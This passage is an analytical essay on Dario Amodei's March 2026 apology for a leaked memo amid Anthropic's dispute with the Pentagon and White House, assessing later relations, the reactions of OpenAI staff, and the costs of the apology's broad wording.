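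Altman made his "bad for society" remark about democratic norms on the same Thursday. It is unclear whether he spoke before or after Amodei posted the apology that evening, so he may have been answering the memo instead. The remark is a weak answer to the memo, because Amodei had listed reasons the administration disliked Anthropic, not the other way round, and Anthropic had signed its agreement with the Pentagon six months into Trump's term.

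That Thursday, Trump told Politico that Anthropic was in trouble because "I fired [them] like dogs, because they shouldn't have done that". He almost certainly said this before Amodei apologized. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Fired Anthropic ‘Like Dogs’* reported the remark when Anthropic had not yet acknowledged formal notice of the designation, which Amodei did in the first sentence of his post. Trump was probably not talking about the memo either, since he was explaining why he had "fired" the company, and he had done that five days before the memo leaked.

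Commentators disagreed about the apology. Reece (2026) found the memo "in poor taste, overly personal", and was glad that Amodei had apologised "to correct the record". Amodei had not corrected any claim, but a reader could easily take his disavowal for a correction. Others thought he was grovelling. Techdirt compared the post to a hostage note, and Siegler, after watching a clip of the Economist interview, compared Amodei to Theon Greyjoy, a character in *Game of Thrones* whose captor tortures him into servility. The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* gives a different impression, describing him as "frank and contrite" about the memo but also "in a surprisingly chipper mood", talking animatedly for more than an hour.

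### The White House and Anthropic after March

Relations with the administration were already poor before the memo, and Amodei had been trying to mend them since at least three months before his apology. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that he met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators on 4 December 2025.

The first clear improvement came six weeks after the apology. On Friday 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, at the White House. Axios connected the meeting with Mythos, a new Claude model that was very good at breaching cybersecurity defences. A source close to the negotiations said it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to deprive itself of the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*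 (2026) also reports that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos, and that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". The following Tuesday Trump told CNBC, "I think we'll get along with them just fine," according to AFP's *Trump hints at thaw with AI firm Anthropic* (2026).

By then Anthropic had a product that the government badly wanted, and it had won a temporary court order against the government. A Trump adviser gave Axios another reason for the meeting, saying that "everyone's complaining" and so the matter had gone up to Wiles, who would "hear Dario out". The apology may have made it easier for her to receive a man who had insulted the president, but none of these officials mentioned it. Before the meeting, both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government, so a friendly conversation with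 Wiles is no evidence that the apology had softened the Pentagon's position.

The improvement lasted about two months. In June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users might be able to jailbreak Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models. The next night the government imposed export controls that barred foreign countries, and foreign nationals inside the United States, from using them. Anthropic took the models offline entirely. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an administration official says, "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," and adds that those people were now having doubts. Officials complained that Anthropic had dismissed the warning. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

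A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated" to this one, but that Anthropic had communicated badly in both. Another source said that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be an "attitude fix" to make officials feel less dismissed. If manner matters this much to the administration, Amodei had good reason to apologise for his tone, but the apology had evidently not changed officials' view of Anthropic's manner.

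Later in June, Axios asked Trump whether he regarded Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, and he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He said that Amodei had responded quickly and responsibly to the problem with the models, and had seemed "nice" and "smart" at the G7 summit. He still did not rule out using the Defense Production Act against the company. Since Trump's view of Amodei could change this much in a week, his view in June is little evidence of what effect the March apology had.

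At the end of the month, Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, traced the company's troubles to its decision not to play by "the new rules of Trump's Washington". This resembles the explanation Amodei had given his staff and then disowned. If Kahn is right, officials objected to how Anthropic behaved all year, and a single apology could not have solved the problem.

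On Sunday 27 September Trump had dinner with Amodei at the White House, their first one-on-one meeting. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) confirms the dinner, and Goddard (2026), in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*, quotes a Washington Post report that Trump had spent weeks dismissing Amodei's calls to slow down AI development. According to Axios, Trump invited Amodei personally after a scheduling conflict kept him from a state dinner the week before. Two days after the private dinner, Trump was due to meet the heads of the leading AI companies. Months earlier, some people had advised against a private meeting because, in a senior official's words, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The official did not mention the memo as a reason.

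The April meeting and the September dinner are simpler to explain as the administration's responses to events at the time, above all to the power and dangers of Anthropic's newest models, than as results of the apology, which did not prevent the clash in June. The apology could still have helped a little, for example by giving Amodei's defenders inside the government something to cite, but no official is known to have said that it did.

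In October Anthropic published its share-offering prospectus, which had to warn buyers about anything that could seriously harm the business. According to a 26 October headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page, the risk factors included the end of humanity, a feud with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. So nearly eight months after he apologised, the company still considered his public standing a danger to the business. But by then his reputation depended on much more than the memo. Axios reported in September that Trump's allies were circulating talking points about his role in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that *Saturday Night Live* had mocked his personality and his views on AI safety.

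Amodei does not appear to have discussed the memo in public again after the Economist interview, or to have clarified what he disavowed.

### Why he had reason to apologise

On 5 March both sides still had reasons to settle. Michael had called an agreement "very close" on the morning of the leak, and on the night of the apology the Pentagon was still using Claude to support operations in Iran, a source told Axios. Some of Anthropic's investors had contacted the administration to calm the dispute, according to a Reuters report cited by The Information. The memo made a settlement embarrassing, because any official who signed one would have been making peace with a man who had just accused the department of lying and the president of enjoying dictator-style praise. By apologising, Amodei gave officials an answer to that objection without giving up the red lines or the lawsuit.

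The attempt failed with the Pentagon. Hegseth had already signed the determination, the two sides still disagreed about the contract, and Michael ruled out talks within hours. But Amodei could not have known how Michael would respond, and an attempt with little downside can be sensible even if it fails.

Amodei also had to consider the White House. A few hours before the apology, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #158* that the memo's paragraph about praise endangered the White House's efforts to calm the dispute. "You just can't give them that pull quote," he wrote. He saw the leak as a chance for Amodei to "express regret and then move forward".

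Dean Ball warned against calling the designation a retreat because he feared that such talk might encourage officials to go further. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, agreed that the department would do "even worse things" if it saw itself as retreating. If Ball and Mowshowitz understood the officials correctly, a public apology was useful even without a deal, because it let Pentagon officials feel that they had come out ahead.

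Ball also illustrates how the memo could weaken support for Anthropic outside the government. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, he accepts that the Pentagon may refuse usage restrictions on principle and says the real question is the punishment. According to *AI #158*, he also thought critics had in some ways maligned OpenAI unjustly. Someone with these views could oppose the designation without agreeing with Anthropic about the contract or OpenAI. The memo made that harder by turning a dispute about government power into a fight between two companies.

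Amodei had called OpenAI's employees gullible, although some of them were openly disputing the Pentagon deal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that nearly 900 employees of the two companies had signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse to supply AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, said publicly that the deal was not worth it.

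It is less clear that Anthropic lost these allies because of the insult. On 9 March, hours after the company filed its two lawsuits, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". So at least some OpenAI staff were willing to help Anthropic in court five days after the memo leaked.

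The brief is weaker evidence about everyone else. Its best-known signatory, Jeff Dean, is the chief scientist of Google, a company the memo had not attacked. The signatories were worried about the whole industry, so they could have supported Anthropic's case while resenting its chief executive. They also filed the brief after Amodei had apologised, and nobody can know how many would have signed if he had not. People organising an open letter want as many names as possible, but a court brief needs only a few, so the drop from nearly 900 names on the letter to about 30 on the brief is not evidence of lost support.

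Other signs are mixed. Mowshowitz wrote that some people at OpenAI were upset, but somebody was soon selling T-shirts that read "member of gullible staff", a play on "member of technical staff", a common job title at AI companies. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". People at OpenAI could still criticise the contract after the memo. The memo clearly hurt feelings, but no one is known to have stopped supporting Anthropic because of it.

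That weakens the strategic argument about OpenAI's employees, but Amodei also had a moral reason to apologise to them, even if it gained him nothing. He had insulted a large group of people, many of whom had taken some risk to support principles he shared. That is also a reason to fault the post for not mentioning them.

### Whether it rewarded intimidation

Critics who mocked Amodei for grovelling also had a serious argument. The government had threatened Anthropic with a sanction designed for saboteurs. Michael had publicly accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military" and had described the principles Anthropic trains into Claude as a corporate plot, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The government then imposed the sanction, and Amodei was the one who apologised. If officials conclude from this that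 threats make companies defer to them, they will threaten other companies, and those companies may give in sooner.

Some people who did not defend the memo also thought the government was punishing Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026) quotes Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. A week after the apology, he called the government's response to Anthropic's refusal "totally inappropriate" and "retribution".

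The Pentagon had threatened Anthropic to make it drop its two red lines, and Amodei kept them. Anthropic sued four days after he apologised. He apologised only for the memo, which he had not yet written when Hegseth issued the ultimatum. He regretted an insult but stood by his refusal, so he did not give in to the threat, although onlookers may not see the difference.

The argument still has some force, because deference may have been part of what the administration wanted. Axios describes the administration as "closely attuned to the president's moods and personal relationships", and Amodei had told his staff that it disliked Anthropic partly for a lack of flattery. If so, the apology gave officials a little of the deference they wanted. But officials who resented a lack of praise would resent an open insult more, which makes the apology look more prudent.

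Gregory C. Allen, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the technology newsletter Stratechery that he thought officials should have let the memo pass. According to TBPN Digest's summary of his reasoning, Amodei had persuaded a generation of AI researchers who distrusted the national security establishment to support defence work, including the development of autonomous weapons. This was a rare achievement; in 2018 Google's employees had revolted against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse aerial images, and the company did not renew its contract. Allen warned that if the government damaged Amodei over a leaked Slack post, it would do hard-to-repair harm to its relationship with Silicon Valley.

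Allen's interview was out before Amodei apologised, since *AI #158* discussed it earlier that Thursday. It therefore gives officials a reason to overlook the memo whether or not he was sorry. Its weakness is that it assumes the memo was what divided Amodei and the Pentagon. The department had decided on the designation before it could have read the memo, so forgiving him for the memo would not have resolved the main dispute. Allen's warning about researchers applies better to the designation. Nolan made a similar comparison with Project Maven after the employees filed their brief, and suggested that the affair could start a wider revolt of technology workers against their managers.

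Amodei had other options, although Siegler wrote that "The reality here is that Amodei had no choice." He could have stayed silent, but that would have left the remark about praise unanswered while his company was trying to save a contract. He could also have apologised for particular insults and left the rest of the memo alone. The pressure on him explains why he apologised, but not why he worded the apology so broadly.

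### What the broad wording cost

Amodei's critics are right that he won nothing visible. A defender could answer that the apology may have prevented something worse, but one could say the same of almost anything he did that week. *AI #158* reported that Trump was again considering the Defense Production Act on the day of the apology, and described its use as unlikely but possible. Trump was still only holding the Act in reserve in June, but nothing connects that with the apology. The apology also wasn't the reason the Pentagon chose a narrow designation, because Hegseth's letter was dated two days earlier.

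The apology's lack of results matters because it also had a downside, though a smaller one than some critics suggest. Robo Rhythms argues that the memo was an unusually candid prediction and that Amodei should have stood by it. But his disavowal makes little difference to the memo's technical argument, which anyone can test whether or not he still likes how he put it. He also kept defending the red lines in public. Kimberly Wehle, a law professor, defended some of the memo's claims in a column for The Hill that Albergotti quotes. Her main concern was that unelected AI might take over decisions that belong to Congress, the president or the courts. Amodei had expressed related fears on television and did not withdraw them.

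The apology makes it harder to rely on claims for which Amodei is the main or only witness. His claims about Palantir's classifier and the Pentagon's request on bulk data matter to the public, and neither was an insult. Outsiders cannot fully check them without documents that remain private, so they have to decide how far to trust Amodei, who has told them that the memo does not reflect his careful views.

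Amodei could have answered the complaints about his manners without casting doubt on his testimony. He could have said that he regretted his remarks about the president and OpenAI's employees, and that he would not discuss the rest of an internal message during a legal dispute. This might have satisfied the White House less, since it would not have addressed the accusations about donations. Apologising was reasonable, but he should not have disavowed the whole memo.

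### Candour with staff

Albergotti saw the memo as a founder's habit that Anthropic had outgrown. In his view, Amodei was still playing the "wise professor" on Slack after the company had raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who wanted a profit. Albergotti thought the memo was unnecessary because Amodei's staff "already knew how he felt from his public protest".

Employees may have known how Amodei felt, but they could not have learned from his public statement of 26 February why he distrusted OpenAI's contract, because the contract did not yet exist. Mowshowitz thought Amodei wrote the memo partly to give employees the facts and arguments they needed to answer Altman. A message with only the technical explanation would have done that and caused much less trouble if published.

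Albergotti did not think Anthropic's board should replace Amodei with a professional manager. He described Amodei as a fast learner who might come out of the affair "a more mature and calculating CEO", and wondered whether Anthropic could then "hold onto its soul". Mowshowitz had a similar worry. Amodei's messages had so rarely leaked that he could speak to his staff quickly and plainly, which Mowshowitz considered "an amazingly great thing". A leak like this one gives any chief executive a reason to stop speaking that way. The apology added to that pressure, because Amodei did not distinguish between being frank with his own employees and insulting people who worked elsewhere.
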